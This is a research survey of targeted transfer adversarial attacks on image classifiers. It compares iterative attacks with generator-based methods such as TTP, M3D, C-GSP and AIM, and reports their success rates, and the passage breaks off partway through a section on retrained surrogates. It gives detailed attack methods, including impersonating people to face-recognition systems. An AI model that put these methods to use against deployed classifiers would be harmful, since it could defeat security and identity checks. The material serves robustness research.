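# Data-Free and Data-Dependent Targeted Transfer Attacks on Vision Models

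## What a targeted transfer attack is and what counts as data

In a targeted transfer attack, an attacker tries to make an image classifier give a label chosen in advance, without having access to that classifier. The attacker slightly alters the pixels of a photograph until a different classifier, whose weights are on their own machine, gives the chosen label. The attacker then submits the photograph to the first classifier and hopes it makes the same mistake. For example, it might label a pug as a sea lion, even though a person would still see a pug.

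Such attacks matter for security because many companies keep their models' weights private, but an outsider can still compute the alteration on a public classifier. Early attempts rarely worked. Far stronger attacks now exist, and many of the best-known ones first train a network on tens of thousands to millions of images, often the same images used to train the unseen model. Some researchers argue that one local model and one photograph are enough. Evaluating that claim requires a clear definition of "data", because papers use "data-free" for quite different attacks.

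### The problem in symbols

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model err. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call the unaltered photograph a clean example. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives the label the attacker picked. The attacker computes the alteration on a local model, called the surrogate, and the unseen model is called the victim. An adversarial example transfers when it works on both.

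The alteration has to be small, because otherwise the attacker could paste in a picture of a sea lion. Most papers cap the change to each colour value of each pixel. This cap, called the perturbation budget and written $\epsilon$, is usually 16/255, which means that no value may change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Write $x$ for the clean image, $t$ for the target label, $f$ for the surrogate and $v$ for the victim, where each model returns a probability for every label $k$. The attacker wants an image $x'$ such that

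$$\arg\max_k v_k(x') = t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where the double bars denote the largest change to any single value. But the attacker cannot compute $v$. So they solve a stand-in problem on the surrogate:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), t).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the surrogate gives the target label a high probability; the standard choice is cross-entropy, $-\log f_t(x')$. The victim does not appear in this second problem. Every addition researchers have made to the basic attack, with or without extra images, is meant to make a solution to the second problem also solve the first.

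The targeted success rate is the share of perturbed images to which the victim gives the target label. Some papers consider only examples that already fool the surrogate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines transfer this way, and *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) computes its targeted transfer rate this way. The two counts agree when an attack nearly always succeeds on its own surrogate, which is common but not guaranteed. In the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the Logit attack reaches the target on 57.2% of images on its own surrogate and 22.8% on a VGG-16 victim. The VGG-16 figure could be as high as 40% if it were computed only over images that succeed on the surrogate. The benchmark's averages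 also include the surrogate, which usually raises them.

### The basic iterative attack

Most attacks on this problem build on one loop. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, give it in a form that serves as the baseline for attacks without extra data. It starts from the clean image, $x_0 = x$, with a running average $m_0 = 0$, and repeats three lines:

$$G_i = W * \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_i), t)$$

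$$m_{i+1} = \mu\, m_i + \frac{G_i}{\|G_i\|_1}$$

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_i - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(m_{i+1})\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ holds one number per colour value, which measures how the loss would change if that value rose a little. The asterisk stands for convolution with $W$, a 5×5 Gaussian kernel, which blurs the gradient. A perturbation transfers better if it also works on copies of the image shifted by a few pixels. Blurring helps find such a perturbation with one gradient computation instead of one for each copy. A convolutional network responds to a slightly shifted image much as it does to the original, so the gradient for a shifted copy is roughly the original gradient, shifted. Adding up these shifted gradients, with weights, is the same operation as blurring the original.

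The second line adds momentum. The attack multiplies the running sum of earlier gradients by $\mu$, then adds the latest gradient, scaled to unit size. Setting $\mu = 1$ keeps the earlier gradients at full weight, and a smaller value discounts them. Kurakin and colleagues report the winning team's explanation that an attack following only the latest gradient falls into poor local optima that work on the surrogate but on no other model.

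In the third line, every colour value moves by the same step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of $m$. If this takes a value more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to that limit. With the settings in *S4ST*, $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\epsilon = 16/255$, a value can reach its limit after eight steps in one direction. The attack runs for 900 steps, compared with 300 in earlier work, and most of them change which values are at the upper limit and which are at the lower.

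Many attacks also apply a random input transformation $T$, such as resizing, before computing each gradient, so that $f(x_i)$ becomes $f(T(x_i))$. This needs no extra images and no training.

### Why target labels rarely carry over

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first study of targeted transfer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories on which many public classifiers train. It used five networks and 100 images that all five classified correctly, and assigned each image a target label far in meaning from the true one. Untargeted examples made on one network caused another to misclassify 61% to 95% of the images. Targeted examples produced the chosen label every time on the network they were made on, but only 0% to 4% of the time on any other. A tight budget cannot explain the low targeted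 rate, because the average change was about 23 on the 0–255 scale (as a root mean square), which is more than a budget of 16/255 permits, and larger changes did not help.

Their explanation is geometric. They took a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish, with one network's gradient along one axis and a random direction along the other, and recorded each network's label at every point. The region labelled correctly had a similar outline for all five networks, so a step that leaves it on the surrogate tends to leave it on the victim too, which is all an untargeted attack requires. But for each network the plane contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, and far from the photograph the regions for the wrong labels differed between networks. The gradients of different networks were also nearly perpendicular. One plane through one photograph is weak evidence for a claim about a space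 with more than 100,000 dimensions, but it is consistent with the transfer rates.

The same study found that minimising the loss of four networks at once partly solved this problem. The fifth network then gave the chosen label to 11% to 46% of the targeted examples, though the changes to the images were larger, at about 30. The attacker needs the weights of more networks for this, but no additional images.

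The loss is a second obstacle. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the surrogate's raw score for the target is $f_t(x') - 1$, which shrinks to zero as the surrogate becomes confident. *S4ST* reports that this happens early in an attack without transformations. The remaining hundreds of steps receive little gradient and fit the peculiarities of the surrogate.

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of speech recognition, proposes what may also be a more general rule, that attacks transfer worse when their targets are more specific. A target in CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, is one of 10 labels, while a given five-word transcript is one of roughly $10^{26}$. If the hypothesis is right, targeted transfer on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, should fall between the two in difficulty, much nearer to CIFAR-10.

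In recent tests, targeted attacks still succeed far less often than untargeted ones. Wang and colleagues ran both versions of BSR, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before computing each gradient, on a ResNet-50 surrogate. The untargeted version fooled VGG-16 on 96.8% of images, while the targeted version produced the chosen label on 27.2%, even with 300 steps instead of 10. On a vision transformer, a network with a very different design, the rates were 54.3% and 4.4%. Other attacks in their benchmark do much better. Averages also hide a large spread between images. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reported a mean expected targeted transfer rate of 0.02, while its threshold for the best starting images was 0.6, which no image exceeded.

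### The ImageNet-Compatible test set

Many comparisons use the same 1,000 photographs, known as the ImageNet-Compatible set. Each comes with its true label and an assigned target label. The set comes from a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference. Kurakin and colleagues wanted images that nobody could have trained on, so they collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. The 1,000 images were the development set, which was open to all competitors, and the organisers used a secret set of 5,000 to rank them.

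The contest tested attacks against defences submitted by other teams, with perturbation budgets drawn at random from 4/255 to 16/255. The best untargeted attack earned 78% of the possible points and the best targeted attack 40%. Every targeted attack met at least one defence that it never fooled. One team won both attack tracks with the momentum method of *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). The team saw no transfer from its targeted examples, so it computed them on several widely used public networks, presumably hoping that defenders had built on those. If so, much of the 40% score came from attacking publicly known models.

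The photographs are new, but the labels are ImageNet's, and in most experiments both the surrogate and the victims were trained on ImageNet. Using new test images doesn't reduce the overlap between the models' training data. The set also favours attacks that can handle any pair of image and label. A method that trains a separate network for each target would need one for every target label in the set, so papers on such methods usually average over ten fixed target labels instead.

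### What the attacker may hold

Several kinds of information can be in an attacker's hands, and they are easy to run together:

- The attacker has the surrogate's weights, usually from a public download. Without them there is no gradient.
- Behind the weights stand the images that trained the surrogate. The attacker need not possess these, though the weights carry information from them.
- The attacker may have auxiliary data, meaning any images beyond the one to be perturbed.
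- Those images may include the victim's own training data. In a laboratory test this is easy, since anyone can obtain ImageNet. The training data of a commercial service are usually secret.
- The attacker may have photographs of the target class, such as a few dozen sea lions, which show what the surrogate's internal features look like for that label.
- The attacker may see the victim's responses, either by querying it during the attack or, less visibly, by trying out design choices on it beforehand.

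In the strict black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the victim model, its outputs or its training data, even while designing and tuning the attack.

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on models whose weights are hidden from the attacker, and sorts them along four dimensions according to what each attack assumes.

| Dimension | Levels, from least to most knowledge |
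|---|---|
| Query access | none; interactive queries before the final attack |
| Feedback per query | top label only; scores for the top few labels; scores for all labels |
| Quality of auxiliary data | no overlap with the victim's data; partial overlap; complete overlap |
| Quantity of auxiliary data | too little to train a useful model (or none); enough to train one |

Overlap refers to distributions, not individual files, so two separate collections of photographs with the same kind of content and the same labels overlap completely. Pretrained models also matter, as a side condition, because a downloaded surrogate can substitute for data the attacker never had. When an attack uses only such a model, Suya and colleagues count the quantity of auxiliary data as zero and judge its quality by the images used to train the surrogate.

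When the iterative attack described above uses a downloaded ImageNet classifier to attack another ImageNet classifier, it sends no queries, so the feedback dimension does not apply. It also uses no auxiliary images. Its data quality is still "complete overlap" because both models were trained on the same dataset. Suya and colleagues found more work in this cell than in any other.

A perturbation generator is a network that learns to output a perturbation for any image in one pass. *S4ST* reports that one such attack, M3D, needs about 50,000 images and ten hours of training for each target label. Like the previous attack, M3D sends no queries, and its images overlap completely with the victim's. The two attacks are in neighbouring cells and differ only in the quantity of data. Researchers who train on extra images and those who do not disagree over this difference. They also disagree on whether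 weights trained on the victim's data should count as data.

In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who knows much less. They dropped the assumption that the surrogate and victim share labels or training images. Because the surrogate lacked the target label, they aimed at a related class that it did have, and some targeted examples still transferred.

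The survey's taxonomy is too coarse for this topic. An attack with no auxiliary images and one with thirty photographs of sea lions both count as "insufficient". The boundary with "sufficient" is a matter of judgment, because the survey suggests asking whether the images could train a classifier to within some percentage of the victim's accuracy but doesn't specify the percentage. The survey also reports no attack that uses plentiful images from a poorly matching source, though this may be the most common situation in practice. Wang and colleagues describe an apparent exception, an untargeted attack called CDTP, whose generator trains on paintings or cartoons and then perturbs ImageNet photographs.

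The survey's practical advice is still sound. Researchers often compare a new attack with older ones that assumed less knowledge. Suya and colleagues show with one query-based example that an older method can outperform a newer one when given the same resources. They found a lack of tests that vary the number of auxiliary images step by step, and they call for such tests and for comparisons at equal running time.

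### Three meanings of "data-free"

*S4ST* calls an attack data-free if it needs only a pretrained surrogate and the image to be perturbed, with no additional images or training. A data-dependent (or "data-reliant") attack uses additional images to train a generator, a single perturbation for all images, or the surrogate itself. These are the relevant definitions for the dispute over extra data.

Other attacks start without a surrogate. *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker can get neither the victim's training data nor a model trained on it. A generator produces synthetic images, the attacker sends them to the victim, and a substitute model learns to imitate the victim's responses. The attacker then computes adversarial examples on the substitute. *KOEnsAttack* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains two substitutes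 at once and steers the synthetic images towards regions where the two disagree. These attacks need no real images, but they query the victim, which the strict black-box setting forbids. The number of queries can be very large. Suya and colleagues cite a related method for copying models that sends at least four million queries to a victim trained on CIFAR-10.

"Data-free" also describes some universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that an attacker can add to any image. The original method computes the pattern from a set of training images. A later method, GD-UAP, needs no training images, though it works better with some knowledge of how the training data are distributed. Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, compare both methods with their own untargeted attack, which perturbs each image separately. They also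 call their attack data-free, meaning that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's training data, not even the number of categories. They do assume that the victim's owner adapted a public pretrained model to a new task, and they compute the perturbation on a public pretrained model.

By this standard the momentum attack is data-dependent. Huan and colleagues classify it that way because, they argue, it works well only when the surrogate shares the victim's training data. Their experiment supports this. On a GoogLeNet adapted to CIFAR-10, which misclassified 10.1% of clean images, the momentum attack had a fooling rate of 12.3%, compared with 25.3% for their own attack. *S4ST* uses the same momentum attack as the baseline for its data-free category. The two papers agree on the attack's inputs, but only Huan and colleagues count the surrogate's training images as data.

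## The case for training perturbation generators on images

Researchers who train on extra images think the basic iterative attack fails because it overfits to one photograph and one surrogate. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, propose learning a single function that must produce a working perturbation for any photograph, so it cannot exploit the peculiarities of one image. If a pattern makes the surrogate classify thousands of unrelated photographs as sea lions, the surrogate probably treats it as a feature of sea lions, and other classifiers that recognise sea lions should respond to it too.

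Training on many images stops a perturbation from depending on any one of them, almost by construction. Whether it also stops the perturbation from depending on the surrogate is much less obvious, because the surrogate still supplies every gradient.

### Auxiliary classifiers and universal perturbations

The feature distribution attack, from *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, was an early way of using extra images. It still perturbs one photograph at a time. Before that, the attacker picks an intermediate layer of the surrogate and trains a small classifier on that layer's output, using labelled images, to tell whether the output came from a photograph of the target class. Write $h(x)$ for the layer's output and $g_t$ for the small classifier's probability. The attack then looks for

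$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} g_t(h(x')).$$

The idea is that the final layer reflects the surrogate's own boundaries between labels, while earlier layers hold features that other networks also compute.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, object that the attack requires a labelled dataset, a separate classifier for each target label and a search for the best layer. They add that it depends heavily on the surrogate, and the figures they collect support this. With a budget of 16/255 and ten target labels, examples made with a DenseNet-121 surrogate caused ResNet-50 to predict the target label for 34.0% of images, and a later version of the attack that combines several layers reached 48.3%. With a VGG-19 surrogate, the rates were 2.1% and 5.4%.

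A universal perturbation uses the extra images differently. The attacker optimises one fixed pattern $\delta$ over a whole collection:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\, t)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over training images. Nothing in $\delta^*$ can be specific to one photograph. Yang and colleagues tested a targeted universal perturbation from 2020, with "sea lion" as the target, 82,000 training photographs from the MS-COCO collection and a budget of 10/255. On a ResNet-152 surrogate it produced the label on 70.2% of ImageNet's validation images. On VGG-16 it produced the label on 1.6%. A pattern computed on VGG-16 reached 82.9% on its own surrogate, 13.7% on the closely related VGG-19 and 0.01% on ResNet-152.

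So a perturbation that doesn't depend on any single image can still fit its surrogate badly. The tight budget lowers all these rates, but it doesn't explain the gap between 70.2% and 1.6%. Under the same conditions, the generator that Yang and colleagues trained reached 29.8% from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, but only 0.14% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152. A generator evidently can improve on a fixed pattern, but transfer from some surrogates remains poor.

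### Transferable Targeted Perturbations

The earliest targeted generators learned only from the surrogate's label. GAP (2018) minimises cross-entropy towards the target, and CDA (2019), which some papers call CD-AP, uses a version of cross-entropy that scores the altered photograph relative to the clean one. Naseer's group, which also built CDA, came to think that this kind of training teaches the generator one surrogate's decision boundaries. Their replacement, TTP, uses real photographs of the target class and trains the generator to make altered images that the surrogate responds to as it does to those photographs.

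The attacker needs a pretrained surrogate, 50,000 random photographs from ImageNet's training set as source images, and 1,300 training photographs of the target class. The papers call the surrogate a discriminator in this role, but its weights stay frozen throughout. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of source photographs $x_i$ and a batch of target-class photographs $y_i$.
2. Make a second copy $\tilde{x}_i$ of each source photograph with a random rotation, crop, flip, colour change or conversion to grey.
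3. Pass both copies through the generator. Blur its output with a 3×3 Gaussian kernel and clip every value to within $\epsilon$ of the corresponding input, which gives $x'_i$ and $\tilde{x}'_i$.
4. Feed the altered images and the target-class photographs to the surrogate, compute three losses and update the generator.

The first loss compares the surrogate's full list of probabilities for an altered image with its list for a real target photograph:

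$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'_i)\,\|\,f(y_i)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f(y_i)\,\|\,f(x'_i)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

Here $N$ is the batch size. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, so the loss adds the divergences in both orders.

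This loss uses the probabilities of all 1,000 classes, whereas cross-entropy uses only the target's. Given a photograph of a sea lion, a classifier might also assign a little probability to otters and seals and almost none to fire engines, and the generator has to reproduce that profile. Naseer and colleagues describe the procedure as matching distributions. In the formula, though, each altered image is compared with one randomly drawn target photograph, so the random pairing over many batches is what pushes the generator towards what the target photographs have in common.

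The second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}}$, is the same formula with $\tilde{x}'_i$ in place of $x'_i$. It rewards target features that survive cropping and recolouring. The third concerns how images relate to each other. Write $z(x)$ for the surrogate's output before it turns scores into probabilities, and let

$$S^{s}_{ij} = \cos\big(z(x'_i),\, z(\tilde{x}'_j)\big), \qquad S^{t}_{ij} = \cos\big(z(y_i),\, z(y_j)\big).$$

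The first matrix holds the similarities between altered images and altered augmented images, and the second holds the similarities among real target photographs. After converting each row to probabilities, the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ adds up the divergences between the two matrices in both orders. The generator minimises the plain sum

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$$

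over 20 passes through the source images. The whole run serves one target label.

In their main experiment, Naseer and colleagues trained generators for ten labels and applied each to 49,950 ImageNet validation photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. From a ResNet-50 surrogate, TTP produced the target label on 78.2% of images on VGG-19, 81.6% on DenseNet-121, 80.6% on ResNet-152 and 78.3% on a wide ResNet-50. CDA scored between 64.6% and 73.6%, and the best iterative attack stayed below 20%. Transfer from a VGG-19 surrogate was much weaker, at 27% to 46% for TTP and 6% to 16% for CDA. Training against four ResNets at once raised the rates on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the wide ResNet above 90%.

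Naseer and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 experiment with 100 labels, one from each of 100 groups of ImageNet classes, in case the original ten were a lucky choice. The average over the same four victims fell from about 80% to 74%, so the ten-label test slightly overstates the attack's success.

An ablation supports crediting the new loss for TTP's gains. On a difficult victim, the matching loss alone achieved more than twice the success rate of GAP or CDA, and one pass of training with the complete method beat 20 passes of either. But when the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the "features" that TTP matches are its 1,000 class scores, so the method still depends on the classes the classifier was trained to recognise. TTP also outperformed GAP and CDA when the surrogate was MoCo, a network trained on unlabelled images, which is a better test of independence from labels. Even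 then, the attacker had to gather 1,300 photographs of the target class, so label information still entered through the choice of images.

### M3D and the disagreement between models

M3D, short for minimising maximum model discrepancy, goes directly at the dependence on the surrogate. Its starting point is a bound that takes one line to derive. If the victim fails to give the target label, then either the surrogate also fails or the two models disagree. Let $\hat{f}(x')$ and $\hat{v}(x')$ be the labels that surrogate and victim give. Then

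$$\Pr[\hat{v}(x') \ne t] \;\le\; \Pr[\hat{f}(x') \ne t] + \Pr[\hat{f}(x') \ne \hat{v}(x')].$$

The attacker can reduce the first term on the right towards zero by ordinary training. The second term depends on the unseen victim, so M3D replaces it with the largest disagreement between any two models in a family assumed to include the victim. This maximum is at least as large as the true disagreement, and the attacker can estimate it without access to the victim.

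M3D uses two discriminators to provide the estimate. They learn to classify clean photographs correctly while disagreeing as much as possible on altered ones, and the generator learns to alter images so that both discriminators give the target label. Training alternates between the discriminators and the generator. TTP's surrogate is frozen, so a generator can exploit its fixed weaknesses. M3D's discriminators keep changing during training, which makes it harder for the generator to rely on a pattern that works on only one of them.

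The inequality is sound, but its usefulness depends on the family, because a victim outside the family can disagree with both discriminators on every image without violating the inequality. Two networks are also a small sample of the ways to build a classifier, so training them to disagree gives a rough estimate of the maximum, with no guarantee. TTAA also uses two discriminators but is a different attack from M3D. In *AIM*, Li, Ma and Jiang (2025) describe TTAA as applying one constraint to class scores and another to internal features.

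### One generator for many labels

TTP and M3D require a separate generator for each target label. A conditional generator instead takes the label as a second input and uses the same weights for all labels.

The version by Yang and colleagues, C-GSP, encodes the label as a list of zeros with a single one, which a small network turns into a vector. The generator copies this vector to every position of its internal map of the photograph and joins the two. If $r$ is the generator's raw output, the perturbation is

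$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \tanh(r),$$

which always respects the budget because $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1. Clipping would also respect it, but a clipped value no longer passes on a gradient. At every step the attacker draws random photographs and random labels and minimises ordinary cross-entropy. No photographs of the target class are necessary.

The main C-GSP experiment used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the 1.2 million images of ImageNet's training set, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and eight target labels, and tested the attacks on the ImageNet-Compatible photographs. On six normally trained victim models, one conditional C-GSP generator averaged 51.1% success, compared with 45.1% for eight separate CD-AP generators. The gap was much larger on three victims adversarially trained as a defence, where C-GSP reached 36.4% and CD-AP less than 2%. Much of that gap probably comes from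 blurring, which C-GSP applies to perturbations during training so that the generator can adapt to it. Blurring CD-AP's perturbations only after training raised its success on the defended models to about 5%, but lowered it considerably on the normally trained ones.

These results also complicate the argument for TTP. Yang and colleagues trained TTP on Inception-v3 for eight labels and found it slightly worse than C-GSP on all six victim models, such as 39.4% against 41.6% on ResNet-152. If cross-entropy ties a generator to one surrogate's boundaries, C-GSP should have done worse than TTP, because it is trained with cross-entropy. The two methods differ in other respects, so this doesn't refute Naseer's explanation, but it suggests that training on many photographs matters more than the choice of loss.

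C-GSP works less well as the number of labels rises. To cover all 1,000, Yang and colleagues trained 20 generators with 50 labels each. Similar labels interfere with each other during training, so the grouping method tends to separate them. It measures how alike two labels are from the surrogate's final-layer weights, then draws a group with probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two labels with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which approaches zero as the labels become alike, so very similar labels are seldom in the same group. With the contest's assignment of targets, the 20 generators averaged 29.1% on the six victim models, compared with 51.1% for eight labels.

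Fang, Kong and colleagues argue in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* that marking the target class with a one in a list of zeros gives the generator no information about what that class looks like. Their generator, CGNC, instead uses a text description encoded by CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For example, CLIP encodes "a photo of a sea lion" as 512 numbers. The generator receives a compressed version of these numbers with the image, and cross-attention layers let each part of the image use the full version. With 200 labels and a ResNet-152 surrogate, CGNC beat C-GSP by 14.7 percentage points. Fang and colleagues estimate that five CGNC generators with 200 labels each would match 20 C-GSP generators with 50 each.

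In *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) noticed that perturbations for "barometer" from earlier generators lacked a pointer and scale markings. They attribute this to encoding the label as a single vector, which has no spatial layout. Their generator, 2D-TGAF, passes the label to the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 and uses its internal representation, a 64×64 grid with four numbers per cell, to describe the target. During training, 2D-TGAF also divides each perturbation into a 3×3 arrangement of irregular blocks and erases two at random. The surrogate must still classify the image as the target using the remaining blocks, so the generator cannot concentrate the target's features in one corner.

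All three conditional generators trained on ImageNet and faced the same eight-label test. The success rates from an Inception-v3 surrogate, in per cent, are:

| Victim | C-GSP, original figures | C-GSP, as the CGNC comparison lists it | CGNC | 2D-TGAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 66.9 | 46.6 | 59.4 | 72.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 66.6 | 36.7 | 48.1 | 63.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 42.5 | 61.9 |
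| DenseNet | 46.4 | 46.4 | 63.0 | 78.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 40.0 | 40.0 | 51.3 | 66.9 |
| VGG-16 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 70.6 |
| Average | 51.1 | 42.7 | 52.8 | 68.9 |

The second and third columns should be identical, but Fang and colleagues list much lower C-GSP rates on two victim models than Yang and colleagues published. The rates on the other four are the same. With Yang and colleagues' figures, CGNC's average lead shrinks from 10.1 points to 1.7, and with a ResNet-152 surrogate it shrinks from 17.9 to 11.4.

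In the DenseNet row, Yang and colleagues report 46.4% for C-GSP against DenseNet-201, while Fang and colleagues list the same figure for DenseNet-121. When Fang and colleagues tested C-GSP on DenseNet-121 after mild JPEG compression, it scored 53.4%. Compression normally weakens an attack, so 46.4% is unlikely to be the uncompressed rate for that model. Fang and colleagues probably copied some baseline figures and measured others. TTP's results also differ between the two papers. From Inception-v3 to ResNet-152, it scores 39.4% in the comparison by Yang and colleagues and 16.4% in the one by Fang and colleagues.

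The ablations are more informative because each compares versions that the same people trained. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, replacing the bare label with CLIP's description raised CGNC's success rate by 0.1 to 3.2 points on four victims. Adding cross-attention raised it by another 3.7 to 7.9 points. Fang and colleagues did not test cross-attention with bare labels, so it is unclear how much of the second gain comes from CLIP's knowledge. Their version with bare labels and no cross-attention was already 9 to 11 points above the published C-GSP rates. This suggests that ordinary training choices, such as data augmentation or a higher learning rate, account for a large share of the progress.

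With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, using the grid from Stable Diffusion instead of a CLIP vector improved 2D-TGAF by 6.3 points on average. Its new way of erasing blocks of the perturbation gained 9.2 points over CGNC's. Liu and colleagues present the two-dimensional description as the main innovation, but the erasing helped at least as much, and it is a simple technique that requires no knowledge of the target.

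### Do the perturbations contain features of the target?

Yang and colleagues tested the claim about shared features directly. They took 1,000 perturbations from a generator trained on Inception-v3, rescaled their values from $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$ to $[0, 255]$, and gave them to classifiers without the photographs. On average, DenseNet-201 gave the target label a probability of 0.46, Inception-v4 gave it 0.44 and ResNet-152 gave it 0.35. For perturbations from the momentum attack, the probability was less than 0.01.

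This is good evidence that the generator produces patterns several networks classify as the target class. It is weaker evidence that only training on images can achieve this, since the momentum attack ran for only ten steps and is far from the strongest attack on a single image. Yang and colleagues also suggest that the classifiers may respond to the same pattern because they were trained on the same data, which would somewhat weaken their own case.

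Naseer and colleagues found an exception when they used an ordinary ResNet-50 to attack other ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. TTP's success was 30.2% on a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose images keep the shapes of objects but have the textures of paintings, and 87.4% on one trained on both stylised images and ordinary photographs. The shared features therefore seem to be largely textures, and a victim that relies on shape responds to far fewer of them. Training on adversarial examples can protect a victim even better. TTP's success was between 0.6% and 4.6% on the two networks trained on adversarial examples with a cap on the change to each pixel.

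The generator needs real pictures to learn from. When Yang and colleagues trained one on random noise instead, it performed poorly even on the surrogate model it was trained against. Paintings and comics are adequate substitutes for ImageNet photographs, though the attack succeeds less often.

The approach also works on face recognition, where the attacker wants the system to accept one person as another. Yang and colleagues trained a generator on 1,000 identities from one face collection, with ArcFace as the surrogate model, and tested it on photographs from another. With a single target person and a perturbation budget of 16/255, four unseen recognition models accepted the impostor in 52% to 84% of cases. An iterative attack that randomly resizes the image succeeded in 21% to 44% of cases.

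### Showing the generator a photograph of the target

The generators so far learn the target during training and need only a label afterwards. Li and colleagues instead give theirs, AIM, a photograph of the target class every time it runs. At several layers of the generator, convolutions turn the resized guiding photograph into a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$, which adjust the generator's own features $u$:

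$$u' = (1+\alpha)\,u + \beta.$$

The generator is trained to use this information through two losses. The first moves the surrogate's class scores for the altered image towards those for the guiding photograph, and keeps them at least a set distance from those for the clean image. The second acts on features in an intermediate layer, increasing their similarity to those of the guiding photograph and reducing their similarity to those of the clean image. With ResNet-152 as surrogate, average success was 16.5% with the first loss alone, 42.1% with the second alone, and 61.5% with both. These results are some of the better evidence that intermediate features transfer better than class scores, an idea the feature distribution attack also relied on.

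For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained generators for three labels (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog) in one pass over ImageNet, and tested them on ten models with a budget of 16/255. TTP averaged 42.6% and AIM 61.5%. Those averages include the surrogate, ResNet-152. Without it, AIM still leads, by 57.5% to 36.5%. On the three vision transformers, TTP averaged only 5.8% and AIM 21.0%. The original TTP experiments covered only convolutional networks, so they are weak evidence of how well it transfers to other architectures.

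Three labels are a small sample, and the choice of guiding photograph matters. For the owl, a random photograph gave an average of 57.2%, and the best one that Li and colleagues picked by hand gave 65.1%. The photograph that CLIP chose as the best match for the label did worse than a random one, at 51.2%. An attacker could find a picture of an owl in seconds, but would have no victim model to test which picture works best.

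### Training cost and the single forward pass

To target one label, TTP makes 20 passes over 50,000 photographs, producing a million altered images and as many augmented ones before the attacker has perturbed the photograph they care about. The attacker must repeat this training for each new label. Conditional generators cover many labels with one round of training, but have a lower success rate on each.

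As a compromise, Fang and colleagues train one CGNC generator for ten passes, then fine-tune a copy for each important label for another five, erasing random patches of the perturbation during fine-tuning. With Inception-v3 as the source model, fine-tuning raised the average success rate over six victim models from 52.8% to 70.0%. They calculate that for eight labels this approach saves more than 100 passes over the training data compared with single-label methods. Eight TTP generators take 160 passes and CGNC with fine-tuning takes 50, but a TTP pass covers 50,000 photographs, while the full ImageNet training set has 1.2 million. If each CGNC pass covers the full set, CGNC processes about 60 million images and TTP processes eight million.

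Training a generator takes extra computation, but it happens only once. C-GSP then needs about 15 milliseconds per photograph with Inception-v3, while Yang and colleagues report 3.9 seconds for a 300-step iterative attack. AIM's extra module raises its generator's time from 3.0 to 7.8 milliseconds, which hardly matters. This speed is a strong advantage for someone who wants to push millions of photographs towards a few labels, as Yang and colleagues envisage. Someone with one photograph and one label still has to complete the whole training run.

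## The case for retraining the surrogate or borrowing an image generator

An attacker with extra images can train the surrogate further instead of training a perturbation generator, then run the ordinary iterative attack on the retrained surrogate. One round of training works for every photograph and target label, whereas TTP and M3D need a new generator for each label. The attacker can also download a pretrained image generator and use what it has learned about photographs to shape the perturbation, in which case they may not need to train anything.

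The evidence for both approaches is thinner than for perturbation generators, mainly because most of the experiments are untargeted.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right label even when someone has altered the image. It solves

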